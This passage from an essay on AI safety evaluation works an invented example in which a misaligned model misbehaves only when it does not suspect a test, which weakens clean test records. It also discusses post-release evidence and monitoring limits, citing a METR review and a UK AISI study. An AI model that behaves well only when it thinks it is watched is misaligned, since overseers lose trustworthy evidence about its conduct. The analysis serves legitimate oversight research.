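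An invented example shows how much this could weaken a test. Suppose a good model never misbehaves, while a bad model misbehaves in 30% of the scenarios that it doesn't identify as likely tests and in none of the others. If the bad model never identifies a scenario as a likely test, it has less than one chance in a thousand of completing twenty scenarios without misbehaving, so a clean record favours the good model by about 1,250 to 1. If it does so 96% of the time, its chance of a clean record rises to about 79%, and such a record favours the good model by only 1.3 to 1. After seeing a clean record, developers who started with a 20% probability that their model was good would end with 99.7% in the first case and 24% in the second.

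The second figure is close to a worst case, because the 96% measures how often a model considered that it might be in a test, not how often this changed what it did. But developers who want to rely on behavioural tests need some evidence that suspecting a test makes little difference to a model's behaviour, and they can't get that evidence just by running more tests of the same kind.

Experience after release avoids some of this difficulty, since most users aren't testing the model. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR was more confident that the risk was low because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is good evidence about common situations but much weaker evidence about rare ones. Situations in which a misaligned model would do serious harm may be rare in ordinary use,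 just as the original hospital produces no unmarked scans of patients with lesions.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from UK AISI, concludes that developers can't yet guarantee that their most advanced systems will always behave as intended. It therefore stresses watching what the systems do in use and blocking harmful actions. Similarly, a hospital that has a doctor check every scan can limit the harm from a mark classifier without knowing that it has one. This works only as long as the doctor can spot the classifier's mistakes, and the study found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor language models are weakening.
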